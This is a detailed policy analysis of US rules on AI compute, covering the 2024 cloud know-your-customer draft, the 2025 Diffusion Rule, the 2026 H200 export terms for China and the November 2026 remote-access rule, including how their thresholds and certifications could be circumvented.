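The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to reach foreign customers through the companies that rented chips to them. Its draft rule of 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software.

Each provider would ask every new customer for a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it used. It would also ask who the customer's beneficial owners were, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners using methods it chose. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account,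 and tell BIS each year how often it had failed to verify someone.

American resellers would have the same duties. A provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran equivalent checks, and would have to stop dealing with it within 30 days if evidence showed that it did not. But BIS did not count the foreign subsidiary of an American company as an American provider, so a customer might have avoided the checks by signing up with a subsidiary that ran its own data centre abroad.

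The draft would also require providers to report, within 15 days, any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. Awareness of a high probability would count as knowledge. The report would identify the customer, describe how it protected its model weights, and estimate the training run's number of operations, start and end dates and type of chip. In one of BIS's examples, an American company has to report an investment in a foreign company, made partly in credits for computing time, because it has reason to believe the credits will be used to train such a model. BIS left the technical threshold to a later announcement.

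BIS's cost estimates show how little it knew about small providers. It counted about 25 main providers, then added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although most probably did not resell cloud services. That gave a range of 25 to 1,837 firms and an annual cost of about $270,000 to $171.7 million. Even the high estimate assumed that each firm would have to check only 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks far too low for the largest providers. At BIS's figure of 20 minutes per customer, checking 100,000 new accounts would take a provider about 33,000 hours.

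BIS refused to exempt small providers as a class, because attackers could switch to them. But a reseller could adopt its supplier's checking procedures, and a provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption.

BIS has apparently not finalized the proposed rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as not yet enacted. The customer checks rest mainly on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency. The training reports and the rules for foreign resellers came from the order that President Trump revoked. BIS could probably still finalize the customer checks, but it would need a new legal basis for the training reports and reseller rules.

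### Checks for the largest customers

Shortly before Biden signed the 2023 order, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a different way to divide the work. BIS's draft would have checked foreign customers of any size. Their scheme would check only customers using enough compute to train a leading model, but would include American ones. It would work as follows:

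1. The provider adds up each customer's use from its billing records. It issues warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold.
2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies its legal identity, directors and beneficial owners, and asks for a general account of what the compute is for. If the customer has not passed by then, it loses access.
3. The provider keeps records of the compute it supplied or refused, and watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose.
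4. It compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles set by the government and reports any match.

A customer might match a profile if it is on a sanctions or export-control list, has strong ties to a country of concern, cannot explain where its money comes from, or requests much more compute than leading models typically need. Most large customers would meet none of these criteria, so the government would receive few reports and would not automatically learn of every large training run.

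Egan and Heim first suggested a threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In December 2023, they supported the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). They calculated that a 60-day run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at cloud prices. Running 48,000 chips for 60 days uses about 70 million chip-hours.

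In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of such thresholds in the quarterly reporting plan. Egan and Heim accept that better training methods can produce the same capability with less compute, and want the threshold reviewed regularly. They also concede that some smaller specialised models could help people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Reviews can correct for better methods, but any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would miss those smaller models.

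The scheme borrows from banking, where rules had little effect until regulators enforced them. American banks reported few large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, when regulators were not enforcing the duty to report them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim therefore want penalties, rewards for whistleblowers and the power to order providers to cut off customers.

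### Customers below the threshold

Structuring can defeat the early warnings as well as the threshold. If the threshold is 70 million chip-hours and a customer rents 34 million from each of three providers, it uses 102 million in total, but no provider sees the 35 million needed to issue the 50 per cent warning.

Splitting a single training run this way is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data over fast links, so evasions of this kind by the largest developers are probably rare. This difficulty is less of an obstacle to a customer that splits up its experiments, data preparation and smaller models.

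Heim and Egan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Harvard, also worried that a Chinese developer could rent American chips for many small jobs and keep its own chips free for a large training run. Each rental would be harmless by itself, like the allotted hours in the earlier vaccine example.

Under one proposed remedy, cloud providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country would give officials a reason to investigate, though the totals would not identify the customers responsible. Under a second, providers would compare lists of customers approaching the threshold. They could keep their other customers' names private by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists.

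The comparison works only if a customer appears under the same identity each time. A customer that rents through three shell companies would produce no match unless each provider had found the common owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

### What a provider can tell without reading the customer's data

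Large customers usually have to negotiate with a provider for a cluster. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, this was normal for orders of more than 512 AI chips. A provider would therefore almost certainly notice a customer asking for 48,000. Working out what the customer did with them is harder:

| What the provider sees | What it suggests | Where the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and type of chip | The most operations the customer could have performed | The chips may have been idle, or working on many separate models |
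| Size of the cluster and speed of its links | A large, tightly connected cluster suggests training | The customer may use it for something else |
| Traffic leaving the cluster | Steady traffic to many internet addresses suggests a model answering users | A model producing text in bulk for its owner sends little traffic out |
| Activity across the chips | Thousands of chips performing the same step and pooling results suggest training | The provider needs closer monitoring, which some security features block |

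Converting chip-hours to operations requires an assumption about how fast the chips run. At its full 16-bit speed, an H100 cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 28 million chip-hours. At the 40 per cent of peak speed that Heim and Egan assume, it would take 70 million. A cautious provider that used the 28 million figure would flag customers long before they reached 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim estimate that, with experiments included, a developer's total use could be two to four times what goes into the final training run.

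The patterns in the last two rows differ because, during training, all the chips work on one model and regularly combine their results. When a finished model serves the public, small groups of chips can work separately, and demand often falls at night. But developers now also train models by having them generate many answers and learn from the best ones, which mixes the two patterns in one job.

Heim and Egan argue that providers can distinguish large training runs with high accuracy, and note that Amazon's cloud service already detects cryptocurrency mining. They describe their list of indicators as early research and give no measured error rates. Some of the indicators seem hard to reconcile with their assurance that the scheme needs no system-level access. Providers can get chip-hours from billing records, but to identify which routines a chip is running, they would have to observe the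 customer's work quite closely.

None of these signals shows what a model is for. A language model and a model of military communications could produce very similar network traffic. The provider has to ask the customer, and Egan and Heim admit that the answer can be difficult to verify.

### Privacy, secrets, cost and customers who leave

Egan and Heim's main reply on privacy is that providers would rely on information they already have and would not read code or data. That does not settle the dispute over identifying customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that BIS's draft would force providers to disclose details such as telephone and card numbers, which the Stored Communications Act forbids them to hand over without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also objected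 that American customers would have to prove they were American. BIS had told earlier commenters that the data it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but CDT asked it to explain how the training reports complied with the Act.

Developers had a different concern, confidentiality, because quarterly reports would describe their future models and security measures. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protects companies against disclosure to competitors, but not against spies who break into government files. When BIS published the proposal, it was still asking for advice on how to store the reports.

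Heim and Egan contrast the cost of their scheme with that of banking, where checks on financial crime cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. Banks have to check every customer, while only a handful of AI developers would approach 10²⁶ operations. This is a good argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't justify BIS's draft, under which a small reseller would have to check a foreign customer renting a single server.

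Customers who dislike the checks can also rent from a foreign provider, as some commenters warned BIS as early as 2021. Heim and Egan reply that American companies dominate the market, and that customers often need a data centre nearby or in a particular legal jurisdiction. They expect these advantages to weaken over time, and recommend agreeing common rules with other countries. They also warn that American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners, in which case the United States could no longer track the customers and would lose some control over the chips.

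### What developers and providers must disclose in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the duty that the United States abandoned. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that the draft law had no requirements based on compute, but the final Act of 2024 has them. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must generally record the computing resources and time used for training, and give the records to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of some open-source models are exempt. If training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. These duties have applied since August 2025. They cover model development and do not require cloud companies to report who rents their chips.

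California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety plan. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used. An earlier California bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a leading model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

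No general federal duty appears to have replaced the 2023 order, but the export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help officials estimate how much compute a site has, but would not show who is renting it.

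## Export quotas for AI chips: the 2025 Diffusion Rule and the 2026 terms for sales to China

The reporting plans left companies free to decide how much computing power to build and where. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to limit both outside the United States. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped others depending on where they were based and how many chips they wanted. A year later, BIS set terms for selling H200-class chips to China that tied the permitted quantity to the seller's shipments to American customers.

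### Three groups of countries

The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Companies based there could generally buy as many chips as they wanted. The most restricted group consisted of Macau and 22 countries listed by the law firm Perkins Coie, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence for these destinations, a policy known as a presumption of denial.

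Every other country, including both India and Iceland, had the same basic cap of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 as a whole. The cap could double if the country's government gave the US government satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips. Heim and Egan estimate that a country's entire cap would have been just enough for one 60-day training run of 10²⁶ operations at a time.

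BIS planned to count the chips it licensed rather than the chips that arrived. Each application needed a firm purchase order, which made it harder for sellers to reserve part of a country's cap for customers they had not yet found. BIS would normally approve applications until the licensed total reached the cap and refuse them afterwards, which favoured whoever applied first. One company ordering 40,000 H100s could have taken four-fifths of a country's cap in the first month.

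Chips that broke down or left the country were supposed to stop counting towards the cap, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have had to find out when that happened. BIS promised regular public updates, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* includes a dashboard for each country's running total.

### Who could buy, and what they had to report

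The country cap applied only to ordinary licences, so buyers who qualified for another route in the table did not use it up. "Outsiders" here means companies based or located outside the trusted group.

| Route | Limit, in H100s | What the buyer promised | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for trusted countries | None | Not to pass the chips to outsiders or let outsiders train the most advanced models on them | The buyer's certificate, if its total reached about 16,000 |
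| Small-buyer exception | About 1,700 a year | Not to pass the chips to prohibited users, and that it had not used up its yearly limit | The certificate, and a notice when the buyer reached the limit |
| Ordinary licence | The country's cap, about 49,900 | To buy the quantity in the purchase order | An application stating the total TPP |
| National approval | A separate allotment for each company in each country | To follow security and use guidelines | Half-yearly inventories and a list of customers |
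| Universal approval | Percentages of the company's worldwide total | To follow the same guidelines | Half-yearly accounts of its chips, and notice of new sites |

A separate exception covered chips moving through factories and warehouses. The companies shipping them had to be able to account for the chips that entered and left each site, and had to update their records at least every six months.

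A buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its location. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not use the exception for trusted countries. BIS said that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed, and a rule based only on delivery addresses would have missed these purchases.

### The exception for small buyers

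The small-buyer exception let each recipient obtain up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or 1,699 H100s. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $51 million, so some substantial companies could use the exception. But 1,699 chips are very few for training a leading model. At the speed Heim and Egan assume, they would take almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The seller had to obtain a certificate from the buyer and email a copy to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The buyer had to write to BIS only when it had received its full yearly amount, so most small buyers would never have had to file a report.

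The Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) states that sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors. This kept the seller in direct contact with the final buyer and avoided the long chains that had made wartime orders hard to trace. It also inconvenienced the smallest customers. A hospital that wanted one eight-chip server might normally buy it from a local dealer, and that sale would have needed a different authorisation.

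### Splitting an order among affiliates

A company in a capped country that wants about 17,000 H100s without applying for a licence could set up ten subsidiaries and have each order 1,699 chips from a different seller. Each seller would see an order within the limit.

The rule dealt with this by treating the ultimate parent company that owned the chips as the recipient. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the limit applied to the total that parent received from all sellers. The ten orders would have counted as orders from one buyer, and only the first would have been legal. The War Production Board had dealt with the same question only in a later interpretation.

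Detecting the violation would have been harder, because each seller depended on what the buyer certified. BIS would have had all ten certificates, but the form asked only for a general description of the goods, not the number of chips. BIS would have needed shipping records to work out the total and would have had to know that the ten names belonged to one group.

The certification form also had a gap. BIS explained that the buyer had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the regulation required the buyer to certify only that it had not already received the full amount. A company with 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign this and then order 1,000 more, although the purchase would still have been illegal.

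Buyers could also get around the limit without subsidiaries. A buyer could take 1,699 chips in December and another 1,699 in January, because the limit restarted each calendar year. Ten companies with different owners could each buy the maximum and rent all of the chips to the same customer. The exception did not allow them to transfer the chips to that customer, but its certificate, unlike the one for trusted countries, had no special limit on renting. The general bans on certain users and uses still applied.

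If ten unrelated buyers in one country had each used the full exception in all three years, they would have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's cap. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap, so buyers there could still have bought another 49,900 under licence.

### Approval for large data centres

Companies that needed far more chips could apply for approval as "validated end users". BIS would examine each company once and then let suppliers ship to that company's approved data centres without a licence for each order.

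National approval was open to companies based anywhere except Macau and the countries facing a presumption of denial. Each approval covered one country and gave the company its own allotment there, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s. BIS set these figures about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, so its total computing power could grow far beyond the country cap.

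Universal approval was for companies based in trusted countries. A single approval let them build in any country except those facing a presumption of denial. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in trusted countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

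An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep 500,000 at home and another 250,000 either at home or in the other trusted countries. It could put the remaining 250,000 in capped countries, but only 70,000 in each, so it would need at least four of them to place all 250,000. One such company could put more computing power in a country than the country's whole cap allowed, although the company would own the chips.

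To check these percentages, BIS would have needed to know how much computing power the company owned worldwide. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, required half-yearly reports that also covered the company's parents and subsidiaries. The reports had to include chips not yet installed and record losses, failures and resales. The export rule would therefore have given officials regular figures on chips inside the United States. The separate plan for quarterly reports on large clusters there never took effect.

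The limits counted the computing power a company owned. Capacity it rented from another company would not have counted towards its percentages, although both the owner and the operator of an approved data centre needed approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 748* required companies with national approval to list their current customers every six months, but not companies with universal approval. Both had to keep records of how people used the system and let officials inspect their records and sites. BIS could have asked an American cloud company with universal approval who was renting its chips in Malaysia, but the company would not have had to volunteer the names.

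The guidelines also barred approved companies from training the most advanced models in capped countries, or for customers based there, without permission. Companies had to vet staff, protect shipments in transit and have an accredited outside assessor certify their security every year. BIS could revoke the approval of any company that broke the rules. Losing approval would probably have deterred a cloud company with plans to expand abroad more than a fine.

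The main regulation set half-yearly reports for 15 January and 15 July, but the guidelines asked for the more detailed chip accounts on different dates, 1 February and 1 August. Only companies with large data centres would have had to file them, and most such companies already keep detailed inventories.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Training those models required thousands of chips in one place, so BIS wanted the largest clusters in countries where theft and diversion were least likely. A worldwide licence requirement would also let officials see where chips went and who was using them. Companies elsewhere could still use American models over the internet, or develop less advanced models of their own.

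BIS hoped the caps would encourage buyers to apply for approval. A company that accepted inspections and security rules could get a much larger allotment than one that relied on ordinary licences. This was a sensible way to get information from large buyers, because it gave them a reason to provide it. It would have worked less well for buyers that needed more than the small-buyer limit but were too small to afford the security requirements. They would have competed for whatever remained of the country's cap.

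Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, but its concern about competitiveness was not unreasonable, because a customer that could not be sure of getting American chips in 2027 had a reason to look for another supplier before then. The strength of the government's reply depended on how quickly other suppliers could offer comparable chips in large numbers, which was uncertain.

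Excluded countries objected to their lower status. The European Commission was concerned because the trusted group included only ten of the EU's 27 members. Dividing the EU was also a practical problem, because a German company could receive chips freely but needed American permission to send them to Poland, across a border with no routine customs checks. Enforcement would have depended mostly on the company's records.

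The Trump administration later took up the diplomatic objection. In a statement quoted by the research company Kharon, it criticised the rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status". The generous allotments for approved data centres weaken the claim that these countries would have been limited to 50,000 chips each. But they do not resolve the complaint about status, because national approval depended on how the US government judged each company, and the guidelines also required an arrangement between the two governments.

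The burden on officials is harder to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 800 additional submissions. It says it handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so the extra forms would have been manageable. But the estimate covered filing and record-keeping, not the time inspectors would have spent visiting data centres or tracing the owners of small buyers.

### A rule that nobody enforced

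Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its enforcement officials to disregard the rule and promised a replacement.

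The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In February 2026, BIS sent White House reviewers a final rule that was due to rescind parts of the text, but withdrew the rule in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

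The delay also caused confusion about older controls. Companies asked whether BIS still enforced its 2023 requirement for a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the rule that introduced its remote-access controls. The Diffusion Rule is still useful as a detailed design for tracking buyers of different sizes, but there are no results to judge it by. Nobody knows how many buyers would have signed false certificates, or whether BIS would have noticed.

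### Terms for selling the H200 to China

Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have refused to license an H200 for a Chinese data centre. The rule that took effect that day, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, provided that the seller met a list of conditions. Meeting the conditions did not guarantee a licence.

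A seller's application had to show that total exports of a product to China and Macau would not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count ran from the product's first commercial shipments to the date of the application.

If a company had shipped one million H200s to American customers, the ratio would allow it to ship 500,000 to China. That is about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have let India buy under ordinary licences over three years. The limit would stop rising when American customers switched to newer chips, but it would not fall when they retired their old ones. Each product also had its own ratio, so sales of the MI325X would not reduce the number of H200s that could go to China.

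Other conditions gave American buyers first claim on supply, much as a priority rating would. The seller had to certify that its exports would not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and provide supporting data. It also had to certify that filling Chinese orders would not divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for American users.

The remaining conditions concerned the recipient and its customers:

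- The chips could not go to military or intelligence users, or serve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Such users could not have remote access either.
- The recipient had to describe its know-your-customer checks and its physical security.
- The seller had to give BIS a list of the intended remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and of users elsewhere whose headquarters or parent companies were there.
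- A recipient that rented out the chips could not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users that it had not disclosed, unless BIS agreed.

Every shipment had to pass through an American laboratory in the United States with no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory checked that the chips' processing performance, memory and connections did not exceed the figures in the application.

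The rule covered only exports from the United States, so chips shipped directly from an Asian factory to China still faced a presumption of denial. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries faced the same presumption. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### What BIS could check after delivery

BIS said it would routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. How much it could confirm depends on who holds the evidence:

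| Condition | Main evidence | How well BIS could verify it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Laboratory tests before export | Well, from the test records |
| 50 per cent ratio | The seller's shipping records and BIS's licences | Fairly well |
| No delay to American orders | The seller's order book | Partly, since orders can be late for other reasons |
| No loss of factory capacity for American users | Production plans | Poorly, since BIS would have to know what the factory would otherwise have made |
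| Chips remain at the declared site | Inspection in China | Only with Chinese cooperation |
| No prohibited remote users | The Chinese operator's customer records | Poorly without access to those records |
| Model weights stay with disclosed users | Computers belonging to the operator and its customers | Hardly at all |

The ratio is the easiest of the continuing limits to check because a few chip designers hold most of the figures, and BIS knows how many exports it has licensed. But the seller has to know where its American customers used their chips. If a cloud company bought 100,000 H200s in the United States and installed them in Brazil, counting them would wrongly raise the ceiling for China by 50,000.

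The laboratory test could catch a seller that described a chip as slower than it was, but the laboratory only had to test a representative sample. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were faster than described, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A large-scale substitution would be much easier to detect.

The conditions on remote users relied heavily on the Chinese recipient. BIS would receive a description of the recipient's customer checks through an exporter that wanted to make the sale, and the recipient would then carry out those checks itself. It might do so honestly, but American officials cannot enter a data centre in China to compare the list of users with the activity on the chips unless the Chinese authorities cooperate.

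The rule set no minimum size for users on the list of remote users, so a Chinese cloud company might have to name thousands of small domestic customers. The list would also go out of date, because the rule set no schedule for updating it after delivery. The rule required no other regular report on how recipients used the chips. BIS could add reporting duties to an individual licence, but sellers could not tell from the rule whether to expect them.

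The published conditions for sales to China required much more information before the sale than after it, although diversion to military users was one of the US government's main concerns there. This differs greatly from the Diffusion Rule, under which companies with approved data centres would have reported twice a year and accepted site visits.

BIS also seems to have underestimated the paperwork. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year, taking 28.3 additional hours in total, or 17 minutes each. A seller could hardly collect a Chinese operator's customer list and security plans in that time, let alone analyse its own effect on American supply.

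### Licences and chips

The number of licences and chips that followed is difficult to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations keep information about licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of the bureau approves its release. The January rule did not promise a public count like the Diffusion Rule's dashboard. The figure of 100 applications was a forecast, and one application might cover a few hundred chips or many thousands.

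A total for approved licences would overstate sales if buyers changed their minds or the Chinese government discouraged imports. A useful count would separate the chips BIS approved from those sellers shipped and those recipients installed. Outsiders also need figures for American shipments to tell how close sales to China came to the 50 per cent limit.

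## The November 2026 American rule on remote access to AI chips

The January 2026 terms covered chips that sellers shipped to China from the United States. A Chinese company could also use American chips by renting time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on these rentals, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments.

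### Renting what Chinese companies could not buy

The October 2023 licence requirement for supplying chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China did not expressly cover Chinese companies that rented them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the ten largest importers. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a company that could apparently rent chips legally had little need of smugglers. Import figures record where chips arrived, not who used them, so they cannot show how much capacity Chinese companies rented.

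BIS first advised in January 2009 that such rentals were outside its rules and repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals for training advanced models. BIS now says in *News and Updates* (2026) that the new rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

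### More than 12 million TPP

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. As in the 2024 draft on cloud customers, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

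By National Law Review's calculation, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but only 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. Because BIS fixed the limit in TPP, it will take fewer chips to exceed it with each faster generation.

TPP does not account for time, so a restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day is over the limit, though it uses only 24,000 chip-hours. If it rents 700 for a year, it can use about 6.1 million chip-hours and stay under the limit.

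National Law Review points out that the control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia. The 2024 draft, apparently still not in force, would have given officials some information about such rentals.

No licence exceptions apply to the new control unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS will consider applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that the factors BIS will weigh are still unknown.

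### Twenty customers with 100 chips each

Lawyers disagree about whether the threshold applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of them together. For example, if 20 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, with no chips in common, the threshold could apply to each company's 100 chips or to all 2,000.

| Invented example | Each customer counted separately | All customers counted together |
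|---|---|---|
| TPP compared with the 12 million limit | 1,583,200 each | 31,664,000 |
| Licence required | No | Yes |
| Customer that takes the site over the limit | None | The eighth |
| Most H100s the 20 could rent without a licence | 15,140 | 757 |

Katten describes the limit as applying to compute for "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track each customer group against it. WilmerHale instead describes the limit as applying to the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule is unclear on whether operators must count separate customers together.

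The wording favours counting restricted companies together. The condition covers what a data centre provides to restricted "companies", plural, and the definition of "aggregate TPP" adds up the chips in a group without dividing them by customer. Under the rule, BIS also expects suppliers to find out whether "any" of a data centre's customers have restricted owners. Asking about a customer renting eight chips would make little sense if only customers with more than 757 mattered. But a plural can also describe a class of customers, so these arguments do not settle the question. Until BIS settles it, an operator that wants to be safe has to use the combined total.

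Separate counting would encourage structuring, in which a buyer splits a large rental into smaller ones. If the operator failed to notice the common owner, a Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s through each of 20 front companies and assemble 15,140 in one building. At the speed Heim and Egan assume, that cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months, while a cluster of 757 would take more than ten years.

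Combined counting prevents this, but it affects small customers that could not train a leading model with the chips they rent. All the restricted companies at a site in effect share a single allotment of 757 H100s. An operator that does not want to apply for a licence has to decide which companies get them, and one large customer is easier to check than 20 small ones. The operator also has to identify every small customer, since any of them might take the site over the limit.

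### Linked data centres

The rule combines "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two sites that work as one. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer analysis describes linked data centers as facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

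If a company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore, and the operator's software moves jobs freely between them, the total is 1,000 and the operator needs a licence. If the sites run separately, each is below the limit. Common ownership alone does not appear to link two sites, and sites with different owners may still count as linked. Many cloud companies connect their sites to some degree, so operators will have to decide how much sharing makes a network "linked". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to document how they decide.

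The rule does not appear to combine a customer's rentals from unconnected providers, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and stay below the threshold at every one.

### The supplier must know the customer's customers

A chip supplier rarely deals with the people who rent time on the chips, so the rule requires it to collect information from the data centre. The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies or individuals directly or indirectly own or control them. It must be able to give BIS this information.

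If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before it ships or obtain a licence. In earlier schemes, a seller could often rely on a buyer's signed statement, and might be protected if it did not know the real use.

The presumption applies equally to operators with poor records and those with something to hide, which could burden small data centres without a compliance department. But an operator with only 200 H100s and no links to other sites cannot exceed the new threshold, whoever its customers are. It should be able to convince a supplier of this by proving the size of its site, although other controls may still apply.

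The duty extends beyond the data centre's own customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts compute for an unrestricted customer if that customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. For example, if a Thai software company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model under contract for a Chinese bank, the compute is for a Chinese company even though the data centre's customer is Thai.

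This is harder to apply to finished models. If the Thai company sells access to its own model to 2,000 businesses, and three are Chinese, it is unclear whether all 1,000 chips count or only the small share that serves those three. Counting them all would make the threshold depend on the size of the company's whole business. Counting only a share would require the company to measure how much computing each buyer used and give the figures to the data centre. Existing contracts may give the data centre no right to ask for them.

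### Chips that never move

The rule still applies after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", an existing term in export law for a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Whoever possesses the chips needs a licence for that change, even if they had no part in the original sale.

A German data centre that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 to serve German companies would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese carmaker in March 2027, even though the chips would stay where they are. It could also need a licence if a Chinese company bought a German customer that was already renting those 1,000 chips, so checking customers only when they sign up is not enough.

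Suppliers that ship covered chips without a licence generally have to notify the recipient that switching the chips to the restricted use later would require a licence from BIS. According to Jones Day, the notice must make clear that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose has to get the licence. After that, BIS relies largely on the operator to notice the change and report it.

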